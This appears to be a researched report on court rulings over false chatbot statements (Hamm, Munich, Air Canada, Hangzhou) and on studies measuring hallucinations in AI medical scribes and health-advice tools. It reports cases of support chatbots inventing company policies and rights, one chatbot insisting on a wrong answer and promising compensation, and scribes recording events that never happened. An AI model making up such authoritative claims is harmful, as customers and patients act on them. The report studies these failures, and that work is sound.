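The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favour. The court barred Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered it to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. The association has published the judgment.

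The case matters to anyone who relies on RAG because correct source documents neither prevented the false answer nor excused it. The company argued that its contractor had given the chatbot only Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false statement about the directors. However, the website had advertised the specialist titles of other current and former doctors at the company, and the model may have attributed those titles to the directors.

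Aesthetify also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no person had decided what it would say. The judges considered this irrelevant. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated in 2021 as an act of the company behind it. They cited the changes Aesthetify made after the warning letter as evidence that it controlled the chatbot. The company had switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and added a filter that suppressed the word in its replies.

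The court thought the company could have foreseen the problem, though blocking a word afterwards may not prove this. People who consider cosmetic surgery naturally ask about a doctor's training, so a careful company would have expected the question and the risk of a hallucinated answer. This was only a fallback argument. The court's main ground was that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct, which does not require foresight. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for a false statement that a user provokes with a leading question.

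### Rules, rights and reasons

The chatbots in these cases all invented arbitrary facts. Cursor's made up a rule and a reason for it, MyCity's said employers had a right to their workers' tips, and Aesthetify's conferred a professional title. Air Canada's, whatever its technology, offered a right to a refund. Neither a model nor a customer can infer such facts. Customers normally learn a company's rules from the company, and the false answer comes through the same channel. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts it, an invented policy carries the same authority as a real one. Moffatt could have followed the link, but Cursor's customers had to wait for someone inside the company to tell them that the policy did not exist.

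Court files and news reports will over-represent false statements about money or the law, because these give people a reason to complain. If a chatbot sends a customer to the wrong settings menu, the customer loses a minute and forgets about it. The reported cases therefore don't show that support assistants invent policies more often than anything else.

### The Munich ruling on Google

Google's AI Overviews are not support agents, but they also rely on RAG. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested, saw an overview that affirmed the suspicion and falsely linked the publisher to dubious companies. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court granted the publisher and a subsidiary most of the interim injunction they wanted (LG München I, 2026).

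German law calls a search engine that merely lists other people's pages an "indirect interferer". It has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer because they considered the overview its own statement. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the reasoning:

- The overview used its own wording and structure, starting with a "yes" to the user's query.
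- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source it cited did not mention the publishers at all.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites for something those sites had never written, so without Google's liability they would have had no remedy.

Google argued that search engines need protection because the web would be unusable without them. The court replied that links already make the web usable, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

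The ruling is limited in two ways. It came in a preliminary proceeding, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The court could also leave open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained to Google on 2 February by email and through its online form, and three weeks later Google was still asking for more information.

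Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that, as a general principle, any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system says. He points out that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm reached similar positions under different laws. Their agreement is only partial. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the overview in question was not false. The Munich court relied on Google's control over its algorithms, which a shop renting a language model lacks. Hamm is the closer precedent for such a shop, because control over instructions and filters was enough there. That ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify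 GmbH* (2026).

### Deployers and developers

Air Canada and Aesthetify were deployers, meaning companies that offer an assistant to their customers. A developer makes the language model or the general chatbot built on it. Google is both in the Munich case. Developers have fared better in court than deployers.

Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised to pay RMB100,000 if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. It also treated the chatbot as a service, which makes the provider liable only if it is at fault. The court found no fault, because the provider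 had warned of the system's limits and taken measures against hallucination, and no actual harm.

The Hangzhou court and the Canadian tribunal both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but only the Canadian customer won. The airline could not shift the blame to its software, and the Hangzhou company was not bound by its chatbot's promise to pay. The decisions are compatible because Rivers did not enforce the chatbot's offer as a contract either. He compensated Moffatt for money lost by believing it, whereas the student had not lost any money that way.

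The US case in Cai's analysis is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and Riehl had not believed the answer. The case concerns damage to a third person's reputation, so it offers little guidance for cases where a customer acts on a false refund rule.

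American courts had apparently not decided a case of that kind by June 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). AB 316, a California statute enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

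DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their website chatbots say. This describes the Hamm ruling better than the Canadian one. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a company that could document thorough testing might have met that standard. Air Canada offered no such evidence. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow Rivers's decision. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, expect South African courts to find the reasoning persuasive but note that no reported case there has tested it.

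None of these rulings decides whether a deployer or its supplier ultimately bears the loss. In Hamm, Aesthetify was held responsible for the contractor that built its chatbot. Such a company's contract with the contractor, or with the developer of the underlying model, will largely determine whether it can recover its costs from them.

### Warnings and "users can check"

Deployers have argued that customers could have checked the answer, but that argument has failed each time. Air Canada pointed out that the right rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would also read the doctors' accurate profiles. The Hamm judges knew of no evidence that people are generally so cautious. They believed that many people trust a computer's answer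 more than a person's, though they cited no study for this. They added, more convincingly, that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

Google pointed to the links beside its overviews. The Munich court applied a rule from press law, under which a publisher can be liable for a self-contained statement on a front page even if reading on would correct the impression. The court also said that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google responded to the ruling by repeating that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

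Explicit warnings have worked better, at least for developers. They helped the provider in the Hangzhou case and OpenAI in the Georgia case. The Munich judges noted that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have weakened that part of their reasoning. It is not clear that a warning would have changed their finding that the statement was Google's own.

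A warning seems a weaker excuse when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company itself. An airline knows its own refund rules, while the developer of a general chatbot cannot verify facts about every campus in China. A warning can also defeat the purpose of the service. New York built its chatbot to tell business owners what the law required, but warned them not to treat its answers as legal advice.

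### Insurance

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer separate cover for losses from faulty AI tools, including chatbots, while some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. PYMNTS lists insurers, courts and regulators among those now making businesses pay for invented answers.

Liability insurance could pay an award like Moffatt's C$812.02 and the cost of defending the claim, which would probably be much larger. It would not replace the subscriptions that Cursor's customers cancelled, because a lost customer is not a legal claim. To set a price, an insurer also needs to know how often an assistant gives a harmful false answer, which can't be worked out from public incidents.

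### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records the Cursor case, which involved an unexpected log-out, an invented policy and reported cancellations. Such an entry doesn't give the number of conversations the bot handled, so the bot could err in one conversation in ten or one in a million. A count of incidents can't reveal a trend either. The cluster of German rulings in 2025 and 2026 might equally reflect worse chatbots, more chatbots, or more lawyers who know how to sue over them. Finding an error rate requires checking a sample of ordinary conversations, and a vendor's reliability figure should be based on the same kind of check.

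The count of known errors is incomplete too. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for 15 months over less than C$900. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared notes on public forums, and reporters went looking for MyCity's mistakes. Most people who receive a false answer lack the evidence and patience to pursue it, and many never find out it was false. When a chatbot promises too much, the mistake comes to light as soon as the company refuses to honour the promise, but a customer wrongly told that no refund is possible will probably keep the product without discovering the error.

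## How often do AI-written medical notes record things that did not happen?

Medical notes are easier to audit than support chats. A recording or transcript shows what the doctor and patient said, so reviewers can count the unsupported statements in a sample of notes. Most of the studies below examined drafts before a clinician had corrected them, so their figures are not error rates for signed records.

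*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI-written medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from differences in the unit each study counts and how strict its reviewers are.

### From sentences to notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. It found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). The team ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of dividing up the work. They recruited 50 doctors, and two reviewers checked every sentence against the transcript, with a senior clinician settling disagreements. The reviewers rated 84 of the 191 (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change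 the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

To count omissions, the reviewers looked in the note for each relevant sentence of the transcript. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were missing from the notes. That is nearly four omissions per note, compared with about 0.4 hallucinations.

A rate per sentence can be converted into a rate per note. If each sentence has probability p of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

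1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the chance to about 35%. The chance of a major hallucination is about 0.65% per sentence, so roughly one in six 29-sentence notes would contain one.

In practice the errors are probably not independent. A model that mistakes whose medication the patient is describing may repeat the mistake in the history and again in the plan. Errors that cluster like this affect fewer notes, so the formula probably gives too high a figure. (The 191 faulty sentences can't have affected more than 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%.)

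The hallucinations also clustered by experiment. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. One of the best set-ups produced three. The 1.47% is an average over good and bad designs, and no single product had that rate.

The study has two other limits as evidence about scribes in clinics. The reviewers compared notes with transcripts, so they would not have counted a mistake that was already in the transcript, and the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was refining the prompts for its own note-writing product.

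Error rates can look very different when researchers report them per document. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the error categories of Asgari and colleagues to 11 AI-written discharge summaries from a hospital in Kyoto. Nine of the 11 (82%) had at least one error. Reporting per document doesn't explain all of the difference, because the summaries averaged 1.7 hallucinations each, about four times as many as the GPT-4 notes. The study is weak evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere, because it covered only 11 documents and its two authors were the only raters.

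### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

Taylor and colleagues studied real visits in July and August 2024, when 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). One draft falsely recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another recorded that the patient was taking methadone. A third included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it.

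The 11.5% figure uses the study's narrow definition of hallucination, which excludes real information that the scribe attached to the wrong person. Doctors found such "accidental inclusions" in at most 33 other drafts. Counting those drafts would raise the rate to at most 21%, and probably less, because some inclusions were merely irrelevant, such as a remark about the patient's ability to use a computer.

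Even for the narrow definition, 11.5% is probably too low. The doctors had no transcript to compare with the draft, typically rated it about four hours after the visit, and spent a median of 38 seconds on the survey. A doctor who has just seen a patient will notice a false diagnosis of diabetes, but may well miss a plausible sentence about a symptom nobody mentioned. The doctors had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had asked for, so the sample may not be typical.

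### Three products, one set of consultations

The most detailed audit so far, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), ran three commercial scribes, which it calls A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary-care doctors with actors as patients and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from audio. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

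Language models did most of the counting. Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then judged each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

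This panel upheld 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different passes often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

The 31.3% figure includes omissions, so it is not a hallucination rate. The panel confirmed at least one omission in 15.4% of the notes, so between about 16% and 31% of the notes had some other failure, usually a false or invented statement.

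All three products produced notes with verified failures, at rates of 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these figures, since A did not have to interpret any audio. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios written by someone who did not know about the planted traps.

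### Examinations by telephone

Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

The patient did report a rash, but the software recorded it as an examination finding. A later doctor will give more weight to an examination than to a description over the phone, and may decide that the rash does not need another look. An empty heading in the note template may have encouraged the error.

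The panel upheld 42 findings of this kind, about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. These counts can't be turned into a rate because the recordings have no reliable label showing which other consultations were remote.

The scribes also filled gaps in the audio with invented details, which is confabulation in the narrow sense. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. It described another patient, who had introduced himself as John Smith, as a 32-year-old woman. None of the products in the audit had access to a patient record, which might prevent many of these errors in a hospital. When the researchers excluded invented identities and calendar dates for this reason, the share of notes with a failure fell from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure isn't an estimate for scribes with access to records, because they could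 make new mistakes when the record and the conversation disagree.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how far their result depended on the way they had counted. They took 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors between them, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again. The evidence and settings stayed the same, but the instruction changed. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if that was at all defensible, and to reject it when in doubt. The lenient one was to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. ("Lenient" refers to the treatment of the candidates. The lenient instruction is harder on the notes.)

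| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0% with the same model and the same notes. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 alone flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone under the strict instruction.

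The 79.0% is a share of suspected errors, not of notes or sentences. The lenient reviewer upheld all 134 errors that the strict panel had upheld in this sample, plus 889 more, many of which were matters of judgement. For example, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

Reviewers can judge suspected false statements more easily than suspected omissions because they can check a recorded dose, for example, against the transcript. Across the whole audit, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. This difference helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit and 54–86% in three earlier ones, where people decided what a note should have contained. Counts of hallucinations should vary less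 between reviewers than counts of omissions, though they will still vary.

Neither standard gives the true error rate. The strict count gives a minimum number of clear errors, and the lenient count is closer to the amount of editing a careful clinician would want to do. Even if 96.5% of notes need some correction, most of them could still be safe.

The error rates that scribe vendors find depend on how they check the notes. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's research team that flagged 35.2% of notes at first, but only 9.1% after it began counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. At another vendor, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians who read the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%.

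### Limits of the audit

Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. Their agreement is less reassuring because they also accepted as genuine errors all 13 panel-rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw. Nearly everything they saw may have been a real error, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected one. Either way, their standard seems closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one.

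The count could also be too low. Nobody examined the 7,780 candidates the first model rated unimportant, and the total leaves out any errors that model missed. The researchers ran the panel only once, so they don't know how much the result varies between runs.

Everyone who wrote the audit works for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if hospitals conclude that scribes need more testing. But the audit used none of Composo's products, and its prompts and findings are public. The notes aren't public because the scribe vendors' terms restrict republication, so outsiders can check a finding against the transcript but can't read the note it came from.

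None of the 142 consultations was a live appointment. Reports from clinics describe similar errors but give no rate. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes entering wrong drug names and diagnoses in NHS records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time, 27 such products were in use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports that both scribes in a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but its information about errors came from surveys, not an audit of the notes.

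### Are notes written by people more accurate?

Doctors make mistakes in notes too, and a hospital choosing a scribe needs to know whether the software makes more than they do. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI notes with doctors' notes for 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024, taken from the database of Suki, an AI scribe vendor. For each visit, a specialist who had not been there wrote a note from the same recording and transcript that the software had used. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They also rated the AI notes as less accurate and wordier, but more thorough and better organised.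 Overall, they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the doctor's note in 39%.

A 20% hallucination rate for doctors is surprisingly high. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies came from "hallucinated content", and some may have answered yes for an ordinary slip or a reasonable inference. The doctors were also writing about patients they had never met, which is harder than writing notes on their own visits. The rate reflects the habits of only five doctors, one for each specialty.

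The gap between 31% and 20% is more informative than either number alone, because the same reviewers asked the same question about both sets of notes. The researchers had ties to Suki, but the finding on hallucinations is unfavourable to its product, so bias is less of a concern than usual. The study also excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, which may have improved the software's results.

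Asgari and colleagues got the opposite result in one of their experiments. Members of their clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and these had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. Each experiment had only 25 notes, so a slight difference means little. They also claim that their best prompts brought major errors below the human rate. The human figures, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study by other researchers. A comparison between two sets of reviewers is weak evidence, given the effect of changing the instructions in the 2026 audit.

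The comparison covering the most products comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians recordings of five staged primary-care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

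Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, people spoke with accents in two of the visits, noise interfered with one, and both speakers wore masks in one. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled especially with noise and masks. Many clinics are noisy, so this is a fair test, but five visits are too few to show how large the gap is on an ordinary day. The scores also don't measure how many statements were false, because a note can lose points for being incomplete or badly organised. So although the study is good evidence that the scribes wrote worse notes, it only indirectly suggests that they invented more.

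Other comparisons have been more favorable to AI scribes. The outpatient trial in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. Such scores are not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people rated 220 emergency notes twice with a similar questionnaire, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

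The AI notes in the outpatient trial scored higher than the clinicians' notes on thoroughness but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The same pattern appeared in the Suki study. A plausible reason is that more detailed notes contain more statements that could be wrong.

### Reconciling the figures

| Study | Notes | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, mock consultations | Two reviewers per note, with the transcript | Hallucination in 1.47% of sentences |
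| Taylor and colleagues | 356, real visits | The doctor who held the visit, from memory | Hallucination in 11.5% of notes |
| Palm and colleagues | 97, real visits | Two blinded clinicians, with the recording | Hallucination in 31% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, mock consultations | A panel of language models, with the transcript | Hallucination, omission or other failure in 31.3% of notes |

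The lowest figure in the table, 1.47%, is a rate per sentence, while the others are rates per note. At the study's average note length, it corresponds to about 35% of notes containing at least one error, or somewhat fewer if errors cluster in the same notes. That is close to the 31% in the Suki study. The Davis figure is lower, as expected given its narrow definition and its reliance on quick ratings from memory.

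Summaries of written records have produced a similar rate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 summarized the patients' files, so the process did not involve speech recognition.

The studies suggest that between one in ten and one in three AI-written drafts contains at least one statement that the consultation does not support. Serious cases are rarer. At Davis, 2.5% of drafts had a hallucination that the doctor rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm. The two best GPT-4 experiments produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes.

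The figures can't show whether scribes are improving. The first three studies used notes from models and products of 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 audit used notes from products in use that summer. Current products clearly still make these errors, but measuring a change in the rate would require testing old and new versions with the same reviewers and the same instructions.

### The most dangerous errors

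A single hallucination tends to be more harmful than a single omission. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, but only 16.7% of omissions. In the Davis pilot, doctors gave 23 of the 41 hallucinations a severity of 3 or more, compared with 19 of the 64 omissions. Omissions can still do more harm in total because they are more common. The GPT-4 notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

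Errors in a note's plan, which sets out what should happen next, are a particular concern because other staff may act on them directly. Major hallucinations in the GPT-4 notes were most common in the plan, and Kornblith also found hallucinations concentrated there. About 30% of all hallucinations in the GPT-4 notes reversed what the doctor had said, and someone who reads only the note can't tell that this has happened.

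Errors involving allergies and medicines were the largest group of failures in the 2026 audit. During one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. In other notes, Scribe C recorded ibuprofen, a painkiller, as nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine. Scribe B halved a dose of paracetamol.

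Scribes also recorded plans and options as completed actions. One note recorded an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's electrical activity, as done when the clinic had yet to arrange it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. In a third case, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the patient had received the splint. A language model also graded the audit's findings. It rated 44 of the 46 findings of this type, in which plans or options were recorded as completed tests or prescriptions, as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

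Most errors are less serious than these. On a seven-point scale of potential harm, the errors in the emergency summaries averaged 0.57, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. The worst errors are often hard to spot because they look like ordinary entries. Few doctors would question a note that says an electrocardiogram has been done, and the patient might never get one. Other errors are easier to catch. Scribe C once entered a patient's home temperature reading as a clinical measurement and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C, a number any doctor would question.

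## How reliable are AI answers to health questions?

Reviewers can compare a medical note with a recording of the visit, but they have no such reference for health advice. Several answers to a question about a headache may be acceptable, so researchers ask doctors to decide what a good one should contain. In these tests, a model may receive a complete written case, a case with a false detail planted in it, or messages from a person trying to decide what to do. Success in one of these situations is weak evidence of success in the others. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models given the whole case named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

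Most of these tests measure bad advice, which is a wider category than hallucination. An answer can contain no false statement and still tell someone with a dangerous illness to wait.

### Written consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test to measure how often an AI's advice could seriously harm a patient. The 2026 version starts from 100 questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. The researchers altered details to protect the patients, then added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks in all.

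To define an error, the researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was. An LLM judge then matched each AI answer to the list, and its verdicts agreed with physicians' about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

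Across 20 language models and four tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinicians' tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The rest were harmful recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue treatment after reacting badly to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested trying the drug again at a slower rate, after giving her other medicines to prevent a reaction.

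The second answer may be dangerous, but it isn't necessarily a hallucination, because a model can misjudge a risk without inventing a fact. NOHARM therefore doesn't provide a hallucination rate. Invented facts probably explain only a small part of the severe errors, although a factual error can also cause a model to leave out something important.

The judge often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up. This strictness raises both the error rates and the share of errors that are omissions. Wu and colleagues say that the rates describe this set of cases, not events in real clinics. The cases were also harder than most visits to a family doctor, since each had puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist.

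All the models did worse on the variants, although the correct advice had not changed. The clinicians' tools declined less than the general models. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinicians' tools worse, perhaps because their built-in instructions already asked for one. The researchers also had models review each other's answers. The gains depended on a strong model being the final reviewer, and teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work.

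Few studies of health advice measure fabricated information separately from other errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, of which only two had measured hallucination and none had tested a model in live clinical use. One of the two tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 60 questions from carers on Reddit. Clinicians found no fabricated answers and rated 93% of the content as accurate, but only 63% as comprehensive. This fits the results of NOHARM, where models left things out far more often than they recommended something harmful.

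The true fabrication rate may be above zero even if none of 60 answers contains a fabrication. If 5% of all answers contained one, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. On 9–11 January, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage recommendations, which are judgments of how urgently a patient needs care. At the time, the tool ran on a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and three physicians independently assigned each to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency. The researchers submitted each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and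 whether the message played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* adds that it recognised strokes and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) but underestimated other emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and early respiratory failure. When the message played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high. Race and gender had no significant effect.

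This was another test on written cases, and no consumers took part, although ChatGPT Health is a consumer product. The 960 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they include 16 versions of each case. A few conditions that the chatbot repeatedly misjudges could therefore account for much of the 52%.

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) objects to the format of the original test. Its instructions made the chatbot choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first, and told it to rely only on the information in the message. The researchers gave each of five models the same asthma emergency 25 times with the forced choice and 25 times without it. The table shows how many times out of 25 each model recommended the right level of care.

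| Model | Forced choice of letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

The format undoubtedly mattered in this case, but the critics' other results do not support their paper's sweeping title. Across 17 cases, replacing the exam format with messages a patient might write raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%, so about 30% of the recommendations were still wrong. Every model recognised ketoacidosis in the critics' own version of the case. With the original study's exact prompts, however, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it in only nine of 16 versions, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 16. Removing the restrictions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

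Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because it was unavailable in their region. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the free-text answers, including the two models' own. Their experiments are a good reason not to read the 52% as the share of its users' emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, but they don't show that the true share is low.

Other consumer chatbots have also done badly. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That label, too, includes problems other than hallucination.

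### Planted details

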